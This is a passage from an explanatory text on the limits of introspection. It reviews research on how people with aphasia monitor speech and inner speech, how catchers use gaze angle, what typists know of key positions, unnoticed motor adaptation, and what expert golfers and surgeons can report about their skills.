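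Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, found some support for each theory. They asked people with aphasia to name pictures and counted an error as detected if the speaker rejected it or tried again. The 64 people who made enough errors to assess detected an average of 40% of their errors.

People who were better at matching a spoken word to a picture detected more errors of meaning (a correlation of 0.52), as Levelt's theory predicts. But this could happen whichever theory is right, because someone who is unsure how two words differ in meaning could both point to the wrong picture and miss the error. Detection of sound errors was more closely related to fluency and scores on tests of mental control, and it was worse in people with damage to the frontal lobe and the nerve fibres beneath it. This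 fits an error-detection system based on speech production better than one based on comprehension alone. Overall naming accuracy had almost no correlation with error detection (0.03), contrary to what one might expect from Nozari's results.

The average of 40% probably underestimates how many errors people noticed. Nobody had asked them to point out their mistakes, and Mandal and colleagues did not count a shake of the head as noticing an error. People who find speaking difficult may notice an error without saying so, which could partly explain why more fluent speakers seemed to detect more. The link with frontal damage remained after the researchers allowed for fluency, so reluctance to speak does not fully explain that link.

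### "I can say it in my head"

Inner speech is the experience of saying words silently in one's head. When people with aphasia say they have a word in their head but cannot get it out, they might mean that they can hear it clearly, that it feels close, or only that they know what the object is. Researchers cannot hear another person's inner speech, but they can check whether these reports predict anything else.

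Hayward, Snider and colleagues (2016), in *Objective support for subjective reports of successful inner speech*, compared what two people with aphasia reported about their inner speech with what they said aloud. When they reported that they could say a word in their head, they were more likely to say it correctly aloud. Their errors on such words also tended to be non-words that sounded like the right answer, as "tencil" sounds like "pencil". Someone who makes this kind of error has evidently found the word but gone wrong in producing it.

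The two people's reports depended on features that make words easier to retrieve, but not on features that make them easier to pronounce. If they had been guessing whether they could say each word aloud, ease of pronunciation should have mattered too. The reports also predicted which words they would relearn in therapy.

Mackenzie Fama and colleagues extended this work to larger groups. In 2017 they surveyed 37 people with aphasia, asking separately about knowing what something is but not finding the word, and about having the right word in their head. Those who more often reported having the right word in their head tended to have trouble producing the sounds of words, as one would expect if they could find words but not say them.

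In 2019, Fama and colleagues showed 53 people pictures and asked whether they could say each picture's name in their head. The same people later did tasks that required them to retrieve the sounds of those names from the pictures, and matching tasks in which they heard the names. Twenty-six people had reported success with nearly every picture, which left too few failures for comparison. The other 27 did better on the picture tasks with words they had reported being able to say in their head. They did no better with those words when they heard them, so their reports did not just pick out words that were easy in every task.

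This is among the best evidence that introspection can survive aphasia, because each report about a word was checked against a test of the same word. But six people gave reports that seemed unreliable. They also noticed fewer of their spoken errors than the rest of the group and had more severe language problems.

Stark, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported Inner Speech Reflects Improvement From Language Therapy*, followed eighteen people through nine sessions of semantic feature analysis. This therapy helps people find an object's name by having them describe the object, for instance by saying what it is used for. Each person worked on 30 words chosen for them. The researchers tested naming three times before therapy and three times after. On each trial, people first said whether they had the word in their head and then tried to say it.

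People's reports before therapy did not predict which of the practised words they could name afterwards. But after therapy, people were much more likely to name a picture correctly when they had just reported having its name in their head. This was still true after the researchers allowed for the severity of the aphasia and for features of the words such as length and frequency.

*Inner speech as a mechanism of naming improvement after lexical-semantic therapy*, which describes nineteen people who had the same kind of therapy, found by contrast that reports of inner speech from before therapy helped to predict later naming. The evidence that inner speech predicts recovery is therefore mixed. The evidence that it goes with success at the moment of naming is stronger, though people might sense that they are about to succeed and describe this as having the word in their head.

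### Silent rhymes

Researchers can also test inner speech without asking people to describe it. In *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015) showed people pairs of pictures and asked them to judge silently whether the names rhymed. Half of the rhyming pairs had different spellings, like "box" and "socks", so people could not rely on imagining the written words. The eleven people with aphasia had Broca's, conduction or anomic aphasia, and all understood speech fairly well.

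| Result | People with aphasia | People without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 11 | 12 |
| Average number correct out of 40 | 21.6 | 36.4 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.2 | 2.7 |

The people with aphasia did little better than chance when they judged rhymes silently. Yet when the experimenter read pairs of words aloud, they judged more than 85% of the rhymes correctly. Some could also name objects well. One woman scored 55 out of 60 on an object-naming test and 9 out of 10 on spoken rhymes, but only 21 out of 40 on silent ones.

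On one interpretation, these people could say words aloud but not in their heads. This would be surprising if inner speech is ordinary speech without the movements. But it would fit the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that children first learn to speak aloud and only later turn speech inwards, if the later skill is also more demanding.

But the task requires more than inner speech, because people have to find two names, keep both in mind and compare their sounds. They may also have to try several names for the same picture, since a box could be a "package". Langland-Hassan and colleagues found no correlation between silent rhyming and tests of attention or mental control, but they tested only eleven people, nearly all of whom scored close to chance, so they could easily have missed one. Geva and colleagues used written words instead of pictures, and found that people with aphasia got about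 80% right. Some did well on silent judgements but badly when reading the words aloud, while others showed the opposite pattern.

Someone who fails to match a rhyme may still be right to say they have a word in their head. Under Shanks and St. John's information criterion, a test must concern the same information as the report, but a rhyming task requires more. A person might have "box" clearly in mind and lose it while searching for "socks".

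In *Measuring Inner Speech Objectively and Subjectively in Aphasia*, Alexander, Langland-Hassan and Stark compared people's reports of their inner speech with their performance on naming and rhyming tasks. Twenty people with aphasia and twenty without looked at pictures and reported whether they could say each name in their head and have it sound right. Both groups said yes to nearly every picture, although those with aphasia did worse at naming aloud and at all the rhyming tasks. Among the people with aphasia, the reports had no significant correlation with performance on naming aloud (−0.17) or on the silent rhyming task with pictures (0.14).

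These correlations are weaker evidence against the reports than they look, because answers cannot correlate strongly with anything when nearly everyone gives the same one. The individual results are more informative.

| Participant | Reported having the word in their head | Named correctly aloud | Silent picture rhymes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1003 | 95% | 92% | 55% |
| 1008 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
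| 1011 | 100% | 13.5% | 50% |

Participant 1008 mostly made errors of sound, such as saying "bowl" for "bow", which is consistent with having the right word in mind and failing to produce it. Participant 1011 made more errors of meaning than of sound, as when someone says "bowl" for "cup", and is unlikely to have found the right word every time. They may have had the wrong word in their head and thought it sounded right. If so, they were correct about having inner speech but wrong about having the object's name.

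*Inner speech in post-stroke motor aphasia* describes a similar conflict in eight people whose aphasia mainly affected speaking. They did badly on tests of inner speech, yet reported using it in everyday life. Silent conversation may not require the precise control over single words that the tests require. Or they may be mistaken about how much inner speech they have. Neither their reports nor the tests can settle which explanation is right.

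### From damaged brains to healthy ones

Brain damage can show that two abilities are separable. If someone notices their own errors but cannot understand other people, noticing errors cannot depend entirely on understanding heard speech. If someone can retrieve the sounds of a word but cannot say it, retrieving and saying must be at least partly separate steps. These conclusions also apply to healthy speakers, provided the damage removed part of the normal system rather than creating a new one.

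It is risky to assume that people with aphasia monitor their speech the way healthy speakers do. The participants tested by Langland-Hassan and colleagues had their strokes ten years earlier on average, long enough to develop new ways of speaking and checking their speech. Hartsuiker and colleagues estimated that healthy speakers use both the internal and the external loop, whereas people with Broca's aphasia seem to rely on the internal one alone. Patients can therefore show a possible way to detect errors, but it may not be the way most people do it. Researchers also rarely know how accurately someone reported their inner speech before the stroke.

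Brain damage cannot show how much healthy speakers notice about their own speech. Someone with conduction aphasia may become very conscious of the sounds of words because they so often get them wrong, while a fluent speaker may never have noticed those sounds, even if the same brain systems produce them.

Awareness is hard to study in people with aphasia because the usual method is to ask them about it, and they may misunderstand the question or be unable to put an answer into words. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, Alexander, Hedrick and Stark (2024) tried to avoid these problems by testing how well participants understood sentences, explaining inner speech with visual aids, and asking participants for examples of what did and did not count. Participants correctly gave praying as an example of inner speech, for instance, and feeling sad as an example of something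 else.

The researchers also compared each person's rating of their own language difficulties with a rating by someone who knew them, such as a partner or therapist. The questionnaire included some items with obvious answers, such as whether the person had trouble jumping over a lorry, to identify people who had misunderstood. On average, the people with aphasia rated their difficulties slightly higher than those who knew them did (15.2 against 12.9), so as a group they did not underestimate their problems.

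The researchers then texted 23 people at 30 points over three weeks to ask whether they were experiencing inner speech at that moment. People said yes about 78% of the time, regardless of how severe their aphasia was. Young adults in an earlier study reported inner speech in only 26% of samples, but they were interviewed in detail about each one, so the figures are not directly comparable. People who have just spent a session learning about inner speech may be inclined to report it, and experimenters cannot include a trial in which they know it is absent.

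Such precautions make the reports more trustworthy, but they also limit who can take part. Most of the people in this study had mild aphasia, and seven had so few remaining problems that their test results indicated latent aphasia or none. Alexander, Langland-Hassan and Stark likewise admitted only people who could understand speech reasonably well, and none of their participants had Wernicke's aphasia. The evidence that people with aphasia can report on their inner speech therefore comes mostly from those who understand language well, so we can learn little from it about the people who seem least aware of what they are saying.

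## Catching, typing and correcting a movement

Researchers can specify what guides catching a ball much more precisely than what guides speech, so they can ask catchers about the information that guides them. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) did this in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* and found that most people who can catch either omit this information or describe it wrongly.

### The angle of a catcher's gaze

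Suppose someone throws a ball straight towards a catcher, who watches it all the way. The angle of gaze is the angle between the horizontal and the catcher's line of sight to the ball. If the ball is going to arrive at the catcher's eyes, this angle increases throughout the flight, though it is natural to think that the catcher's gaze goes up and then down as the ball does.

Ignoring air resistance, this takes only a few lines to prove. Let the ball start at the height of the catcher's eyes, with horizontal speed v and upward speed u. After t seconds, its height above eye level is

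h = ut − ½gt²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ball returns to eye level at time T = 2u/g. Replacing u with gT/2 gives

h = ½gt(T − t).

The ball has T − t seconds left to travel, so its horizontal distance from a catcher standing at the landing point is v(T − t). The tangent of the gaze angle, α, is the height divided by this distance:

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v).

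The remaining time cancels out, and the tangent rises at a constant rate from the throw to the catch.

If the ball's horizontal and vertical launch speeds are both 10 m/s, it stays up for 2.04 seconds, reaches a height of 5.1 m and lands 20.4 m away. The table shows what a catcher would see from the landing point and from two wrong positions.

| Time since throw | Height of ball | Gaze angle at landing point | tan α at landing point | tan α from 5 m too far back | tan α from 5 m too far forward |
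|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.8 m | 14° | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 s | 5.1 m | 26° | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 s | 4.0 m | 36° | 0.74 | 0.38 | 9.7 |
| 2.0 s | 0.4 m | 44° | 0.98 | 0.07 | Ball has passed |

Between 1.5 and 2 seconds, the ball's height shrinks to about a tenth, but its distance from the catcher shrinks to about a thirteenth. The catcher therefore has to look up more steeply even though the ball is falling.

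The last two columns show how a catcher can tell which way to run. The tangent rises more and more slowly and then falls for someone too far back, but rises faster and faster for someone too far forward. So a catcher should run forward if the rise is slowing and back if it is speeding up. The difference appears before the ball reaches its highest point. For the catcher who is too far back, the tangent rises by 0.19 in the first half-second and by only 0.15 in the next.

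The same signal works for someone who is already running. A catcher who starts 5 m too far back can meet the ball by running forward at a steady 2.5 m/s. If w is the running speed, the distance between catcher and ball is (v + w)(T − t), so

tan α = gt/[2(v + w)],

which also rises at a constant rate. The runner doesn't need to know where the ball will land, and only has to keep adjusting speed until the tangent rises steadily. Psychologists call this strategy optic acceleration cancellation.

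Films of people running to catch balls fit the theory closely. In the earlier experiments that Reed and colleagues cite, it explained 99% of the variation in the data, and runners usually reached the landing point at the same moment as the ball instead of waiting there for it. Air resistance changes the ball's path, but the gaze angle of a catcher in the right place still increases throughout. McLeod and Maass also built a neural network that received the changing gaze angle and controlled a simulated runner's acceleration. They kept the versions that got closest to the ball and mixed their structures at random to make new ones. After about 50 rounds, the simulated runner ran the way people do. The theory is less certain for balls that land to one side, where researchers disagree about how people combine sideways running with running forwards or back.

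### What catchers report

In the first experiment by Reed and colleagues, 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games imagined a ball coming towards them from 20 m away. The experimenters asked them how they would know whether to stay put, run forward or run back. Only one person mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, and he was wrong about how catchers use it.

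Some of the others said, correctly, that they relied on experience, but they didn't say what they had learned from it. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the flight. If it was halfway between them and the thrower, they thought they were in the right place, and if it was closer to the thrower, they would run forward.

This method could not work. The gaze angle keeps rising smoothly as the ball passes its highest point, so a catcher facing the ball cannot see when that happens. Fielders also start running before then. And because of air resistance, the highest point is not halfway along the path. Reed and colleagues suspect that people were imagining the throw from the side, where the highest point is easy to see.

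These people may have known about the gaze angle without thinking to mention it. So in the second experiment, the researchers explained the angle to 24 students, using a rocket going up and a parachutist coming down as examples. They then asked how the angle would change during five throws: one that fell short, one caught at knee height, one caught in front of the eyes, one caught high above the head and one that flew over.

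Average accuracy ranged from 28% to 98% and was lowest for the ball caught in front of the eyes. Most people said their gaze would go up and then down. Participants were about equally confident in all five answers, and those who played for their university or region did no better than the rest.

This points to unconscious knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion. But the correct answers may not have come from introspection either. Someone who thinks their gaze simply follows the ball up and down will be right about a ball that falls short, and also about one that flies over, because it is obviously above them at the end. They will be wrong only about the ball they could catch at eye level. Reed and colleagues think people used this theory for all five throws, which would explain why they were equally confident each time.

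The third experiment asked people about their gaze as soon as possible after the act, as Shanks and St. John had recommended. Nine students caught or watched 20 balls thrown from 8 m away and paid attention to how their gaze moved. After each throw, they chose from seven descriptions of that movement. A camera recorded the true angle of their gaze during the throws. For each student, the researchers then examined the catch closest to eye level.

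| Description chosen just after the catch | People |
|---|---|
| Up at a decreasing rate (correct) | 1 |
| Up and then constant | 6 |
| Up and then dramatically down at the last moment | 2 |

The six who chose "up and then constant" were close to the right answer. In the example above, the angle rises by 14° in the first half-second and by only 8° between 1.5 and 2 seconds, and someone could easily mistake a slowing rise for a stop. Reed and colleagues reply that, in earlier experiments, runners controlled the rise at much steeper angles than these, so they must have been able to detect it. This shows that the information reached whatever controlled their running, but not that it reached awareness, which is the point in dispute.

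The answers of the two who said their gaze had dropped are harder to explain away. They had just watched the ball all the way into their hands, with their gaze rising, and had been thinking about nothing else. They seem to have reported what they thought must have happened.

Better questions seemed to help a little. Average accuracy for the ball caught at eye level rose from 28% when people described an imagined throw in their own words to 53% when they chose a description just after a catch, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

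A critic could also say that people use something that changes along with the gaze angle, rather than the gaze angle itself, and that they might be able to report it. Reed and colleagues answer that anyone conscious of such a closely related quantity could have worked out the gaze angle from it when asked. Their answer is plausible but not certain, since people often fail to draw simple conclusions from what they know.

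Everyone in these experiments knew that the goal was to catch the ball, but many had a false theory of how they did it. They did not run according to that theory. If they had, their gaze would have risen and then fallen, and the ball would have landed in front of them every time.

### Where the keys are

Skilled typists have a similar gap in their knowledge of the keyboard. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, gave 100 people a short typing test, then a picture of a blank keyboard and 80 seconds to write in the letters. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’*, the participants typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy, but put only 57% of the letters in the right place.

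The typists did far better than chance, since someone who filled in the letters at random would get about one right. The test also understated what they knew. When Snyder and colleagues asked other typists about one letter at a time, accuracy rose to 79%. As in the grammar experiments, people could report more when they had a cue, though still less than they seemed to use when typing.

Typists are better at judging where keys are when they can use their fingers. Liu, Crump and Logan, in *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. One group imagined the keyboard, a second looked at it, and a third typed the two letters before answering. Those who imagined it were slower and less accurate than both other groups. Those who typed could work out where the letters were by observing where their fingers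 went.

Some typists may not need to remember the whole keyboard because they look at it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* describes research in which self-taught typists were almost as fast and accurate as trained touch typists, as long as they could see the keys. A blank keyboard removes the letters these typists may be using, so the 94% and the 57% do not measure exactly the same knowledge. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to hide the letters in both tests.

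Skilled typists can learn to use a new keyboard without memorising its whole layout. In one study, 24 of them learned the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Once they were reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard. The study was testing psychologists' usual view that people learn a skill like typing consciously and stop noticing the details as they practise, which implies that typists once knew where all the keys were and have since forgotten.

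Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, concluded that people can't know much about what they are doing when they type "because we don’t consciously learn how to do it in the first place". This claim is stronger than the result supports. The new typists could report about two-thirds of the layout, and they may have known more at the start, when they had to search for every key. Logan remembered having to memorise the keyboard in a typing class as a boy, so how people learn probably affects how much of the layout they can report.

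### Two loops

Logan and Matthew Crump explain this gap by proposing that two loops control typing, each with its own job and way of detecting errors. Suppose someone wants to type "The table is ready".

1. The outer loop turns the thought into words and passes them on one at a time. It sends "table" as a whole, without specifying any finger movements.
2. The inner loop turns "table" into t, a, b, l and e, in that order, and moves a finger to each key.
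3. The inner loop checks the movements, partly through the feel of the fingers and keys.
4. The outer loop checks whether the right word has appeared on the screen.

Typists can report what the outer loop handles, such as which word they are typing. The inner loop handles the positions of the keys, and it may have learned many separate movements, such as the one from t to h, rather than anything like a map. When people type with their hands hidden in a box, they make about as many errors on real words as on invented strings with common English letter pairs, but more on random strings. This fits the idea that they have learned particular movements between keys, although they may just know the most common letters best.

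Logan and Crump tested the two kinds of error detection in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). They had skilled typists type words while a computer sometimes secretly corrected their mistakes on the screen or inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. The experimenters measured typing speed and asked the typists whether they had made an error.

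| What the typist did | What the screen showed | What the typist usually reported | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an error | The correct word | No error | Slower |
| Typed correctly | An error | An error | No slower |

People normally slow down briefly after hitting a wrong key. In this experiment, they slowed after their own errors, even when the computer corrected them on the screen, and did not slow after errors the computer had inserted. But their reports matched what the screen showed, so they took credit for the computer's corrections and blame for the errors it inserted.

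A bystander who could see only the screen would have given the same reports as the typists. The reports therefore gave no sign that the typists had better access to their own keystrokes than an outsider, even though their typing speed showed that their brains had registered the difference. The speakers who accepted a word played through their headphones as their own made a similar mistake.

The experiment does not prove that typists never noticed their real errors. Someone might feel a finger slip, see the correct word on the screen and decide that they were mistaken about the slip. Trusting the screen is sensible, because outside the laboratory it almost always shows what a person typed. In any case, typists could recognise an error on the screen only because they knew which word they had meant to type.

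### Corrections people do not notice

People can change the direction of a movement without realising it. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, had people draw straight lines away from themselves on a tablet. A mirror hid their hand and showed them the line on a computer screen. On some trials, the computer tilted the line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so people had to move their hand the other way to make the line look straight.

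They did this consistently. With a 10° tilt, a person drawing a 20 cm line would have to finish about 3.5 cm to one side. But when asked which way their hand had gone, people greatly underestimated its deviation. Nine of them were wrong even about the direction, and only four got it right.

The participants might have felt where their hand went but been unable to describe it, so in a second session the experimenters asked them to show the direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed. They still did badly. All of them knew what they were trying to draw, and they drew it. They seem to have assumed that their hand had gone where the line went.

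In other experiments, researchers moved the target instead of the line. When Goodale and colleagues shifted a target while people's eyes were jumping towards it, people reached for its new position without noticing the shift. When Castiello and colleagues moved the target more obviously, people noticed, but more than 200 ms after their hand had begun to correct its path.

How large a change must be before people notice it depends on the task. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people tracking a target could not tell a 20° rotation of their movements from no rotation, even though it made them less accurate and changed the direction of their movements. They noticed a rotation of 60°. In simple reaching, people can report much smaller rotations. In *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning*, Kim, Darley and colleagues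 (2026) put the smallest rotation people could report in earlier studies at about 4°, or one and a half times the normal scatter of a person's reaches. Yet people adjust their later reaches in response to rotations of only 2°, but not to errors of the same size caused by their own unsteadiness.

That comparison relies on separate studies with different methods. The people who adjusted to small rotations might simply have been more sensitive than those who failed to report them, so Kim and colleagues designed an experiment to measure both abilities in the same people.

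Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that healthy people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. Later evidence suggests this conclusion is too strong. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. On 79% of trials, the computer made the cursor veer off course, by about 20° on average. Participants corrected for this, then said whether the cursor had deviated and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5.

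Participants detected about two-thirds of the deviations. Their average confidence was lower when they missed a deviation (3.7) than when they correctly said there had been none (4.6). The farther the cursor had deviated, the less sure they were that nothing had happened. They also leaned towards saying "no", like the people who denied seeing an unexpected shape. Some of the corrections that people fail to report may therefore leave them with a faint sense that something was wrong.

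The researchers also calculated how well people could have done by watching only how far the cursor strayed. With the same number of false alarms, they would have detected 42% of the deviations, but they detected 67%. They must have used something else, possibly the feel of the hand's own movement. However, Pereira and colleagues used much larger deviations than Fourneret and Jeannerod did, and asked whether the cursor had deviated, not where the hand had gone. People may be able to sense that a movement went wrong without knowing how their hand corrected it.

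### Separating aim from adaptation

When a change like this lasts, people adapt to it. In a typical experiment, a person slides a hidden hand across a tablet to move a cursor to a target, and the computer rotates the cursor's path 45° anticlockwise. The first reaches miss by about 45°. After some practice, the person moves their hand about 45° clockwise of the target and the cursor hits it.

For decades, researchers treated this as a standard example of unconscious learning, partly because people with severe amnesia can learn similar tasks. But participants might also notice that the cursor keeps going left and deliberately aim right. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, separated deliberate aiming from unconscious learning by asking people before every reach where they were going to aim. People answered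 with the number of one of the marks spaced about 5.6° apart around the target.

Let s be the stated aim and a the adaptation that the person does not report, both measured in degrees clockwise from the target. The hand then moves in the direction s + a, and the cursor misses the target by

s + a − 45.

The experimenters know s because the person has said it, and they can measure the direction of the hand. Subtracting s from the hand's direction gives a. If a person says they will aim 15° clockwise and their hand goes 43° clockwise, then a, the unreported part, is 28°, and the cursor misses by 2°.

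Sixty people took part, and half of them reported their aim. Their aims changed a lot at first as they tried different directions, and they changed aim more often after a miss than after a hit. The unreported part grew slowly and steadily. After 320 reaches, it was about 26° in people who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach and 34° in those who could watch it throughout.

Taylor and colleagues then checked the subtraction another way. They turned off the rotation, hid the cursor and told everyone to aim straight at the target. People who had been reporting their aim still reached 22° or 26° to one side, depending on the kind of feedback they had received. These errors were on average about 5° smaller than the subtraction predicted, possibly because adaptation fades during a break or when people can't see the cursor. But the two measures were only weakly correlated across people (r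 = 0.36), so the subtraction describes groups better than individuals.

People in the groups that had never reported an aim also reached less than 45° to one side once they were told to aim straight at the target. They had probably been deliberately aiming away from the target during training too, though nobody had asked them to. People could therefore have described a good part of what looked like unconscious learning.

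Later work has cast doubt on whether the two parts simply add up. 't Hart and colleagues measured them separately and found that people with more of one did not reliably have correspondingly less of the other. This alone does not show that the subtraction is wrong. Suppose one person aims 15° to the side and adapts by 30°, while another aims 10° and adapts by 20°. The parts add up exactly, to 45° and 30°, but the person who aims farther to the side also adapts more.

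Chen and Taylor, in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation*, therefore tested whether strategy and adaptation add up to total learning in each of 58 people. On some trials they told people to use any strategy they had developed, and on others to reach straight for the target without using it. They also allowed for two known complications. Adaptation is strongest in the direction a person has been aiming, so testing at the target underestimates it, and part of it fades within a minute. Even so, the two parts did not add up exactly to the total. Chen and Taylor suspect either imprecise measurement or further learning processes not yet isolated. People who relied more on strategy did show less adaptation, so the two still seem to trade off. The subtraction gives a rough estimate of what people leave out of their reports.

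One such process may affect where people aim. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, researchers delayed the feedback after each reach, which prevents the usual kind of adaptation. They then told people that the rotation was gone and to reach directly for the target. People still reached 10 to 14° to one side of it. The researchers conclude that people's aim can shift without their intending it.

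Researchers usually call learning "implicit" if it persists after they have told people to stop compensating. This tests whether people can switch the learning off, not whether they can report it. Someone might, for example, feel their hand drifting to the right and be unable to stop it. Adaptation experiments therefore show clearly that deliberate aim accounts for only part of the movement, but they show less clearly how much of the rest people could notice if they tried.

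### When adaptation defeats a strategy

Adaptation can even work against what a person is deliberately trying to do. Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, had people turn their wrist to move a cursor to one of eight targets spaced 45° apart in a circle. After two reaches in which the cursor's path was rotated 45° anticlockwise, the experimenters explained the rotation and told them how to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise.

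The trick immediately cut errors almost to zero. But as people kept using it, the cursor drifted away from the correct target and towards the one they were aiming at.

The equation above shows why. With an aim of exactly 45°, s is 45 and the cursor misses by a. At first a is zero, so the cursor hits the target. But when a person aims at the neighbouring target, the brain predicts that the cursor will go there, and it lands 45° away instead. Even though the cursor has hit the right target, the mismatch between prediction and result causes adaptation, and a grows. Once a reaches 10°, the cursor misses by 10°.

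At first, people adapted about as fast as others who had faced the same rotation without a strategy, so knowing exactly what the computer was doing did not stop them from adapting. When Mazzoni and Krakauer told them to stop using the strategy and aim at the correct target, they missed by only 19° instead of 45°, which confirmed that they had partly adapted. Habit could not explain this, because people could stop immediately after practising aiming at the neighbouring target without any rotation.

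In interviews afterwards, all of them said they were frustrated at getting worse despite following the instructions. None realised that they had been getting better at hitting the target they were aiming at. If they had been doing this on purpose, their growing error at the other target should not have surprised them.

Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people kept reaching for longer. After about 100 reaches they began to improve again, and eventually they hit the target reliably. They had apparently responded to the misses by aiming less far to the side, which reduces s as a grows. To do this they had to know which target they wanted to hit and see that they were missing it, but they did not need to know why they were missing.

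## What experts can explain about their own skill

Beginners often talk themselves through a new skill. A learner driver may think "clutch down, into first gear, clutch up slowly", while an experienced driver changes gear during a conversation. As people get better at driving through practice, they may become less able to explain how they do it.

In the classic account of skill, which the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner set out in 1967, beginners hold the steps of a task in mind and carry them out one at a time, which takes most of their attention. The account predicts that with practice, the steps merge into larger units that run without attention, so people stop noticing the steps and eventually cannot list them. Psychologists call this change automatization. Beilock, Carr and colleagues, in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, describe an experiment by Fisk and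 Schneider in which people searched through words for members of a category. With practice, people got better at finding the targets but remembered fewer of the words they had looked through.

Typing fits this theory less well, because skilled typists who learned a new keyboard may never have known where all its keys were. According to Vanderbilt University, psychologists developed the theory mainly by studying how people learn chess, which beginners can hardly start without learning some rules. So an expert who leaves out a detail may have lost access to it, may never have known it in words, or may know it and not think to mention it.

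### Golfers' memory for a putt

Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested the classic account in 2001 with novice and expert golfers. After at least 70 putts, the golfers wrote down how they had made the last one, in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. Novices listed about two more steps involving mechanics, such as the grip and the swing, than experts did. Experts gave fuller descriptions than novices of how to putt in general, so they had the knowledge and vocabulary, but they seemed to lack a memory of that particular putt. Experts remembered more when they used an oddly weighted putter with an S-shaped shaft, which upset their usual stroke.

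In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson doubt that these descriptions show what the golfers had been thinking. Beilock and Carr had asked for instructions for a friend, which golfers could give from general knowledge. One expert described looking at the putt, placing the putter behind the ball, looking at the target, taking the putter back, swinging and looking up. Anyone watching could have written the same list, so even a list with many steps is weak evidence of introspection.

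Arsal and colleagues had 52 golfers say their thoughts aloud while putting. Half were much better players than the rest, with an average handicap of about 4 compared with 23. The better golfers voiced more relevant thoughts per putt (6.0 against 4.1) and about twice as many thoughts about strategy, such as judging the distance or choosing the ball's path. Both groups mentioned mechanics less than once per putt, and the difference between them was not significant.

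The better golfers also reported more thoughts when the task was harder. They averaged 5.6 thoughts on one-metre putts and 6.4 on two-metre putts. When they repeated a putt from the same place, their average fell from 6.3 to 5.6. This may help explain the conflict with Beilock and Carr, whose golfers had taken dozens of putts before anyone asked them about one.

The better golfers took about four seconds longer over each putt, so they had more time to talk. The experimenters also knew which group each golfer belonged to and could have encouraged the better ones without meaning to. Counting thoughts also does not show that any of them guided the stroke. But the results make it hard to argue that expert golfers have little to report, because they said a good deal about planning a putt, though much less about moving the club.

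### Steps that surgeons leave out

Experts leave out a great deal when they teach, even though they have good reason to be thorough. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had asked them to describe every step and decision. The researchers compared the surgeons' explanations with a checklist of 26 steps and a separate list of decisions, such as how hard a surgeon can push without causing harm.

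| Surgeon | Steps for which they said what to do | Steps for which they said how to do it | Decisions they described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues' own method casts doubt on their conclusion that experts omit steps because they have "literally lost access" to them. They built the checklists from later interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one surgeon must have been able to report each item when asked the right question. The items also include obtaining the patient's consent and making sure the equipment works. A surgeon who leaves these out probably thinks they are too obvious to mention.

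The interviews used cognitive task analysis, a method that the team's psychologist Richard Clark had written about since the 1990s. The surgeons first described the procedure again in their own words. The interviewer, who had studied the films, then asked about the decisions behind their actions.

*The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes interviews with six surgeons about an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. Each surgeon explained what the operation is for, when to do it and when not to, and what equipment it needs. The surgeons then went through each action and decision, including what would make them choose differently, and said how they would judge whether the operation had gone well. The researchers wrote up each interview for the surgeon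 to correct, merged the results into one list, and sent it to all six for further corrections.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much more surgeons describe when an interviewer prompts them. They described an average of 44% of the 46 steps before prompting and 66% afterwards. When three surgeons taught the same neck operation, they left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a standard list, and said how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

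With a cue, the surgeons could therefore report about two-fifths of the steps they had left out of their unprompted descriptions. Shanks and St. John raised the same problem about laboratory tests of awareness, where people also knew more than an open question revealed. It is less clear why the surgeons never mentioned a third of the steps on the list. They may have been unable to report those steps, or the interviewer's questions may not have brought them to mind. Some surgeons may not perform every step, since the researchers compiled the list from interviews with several people.

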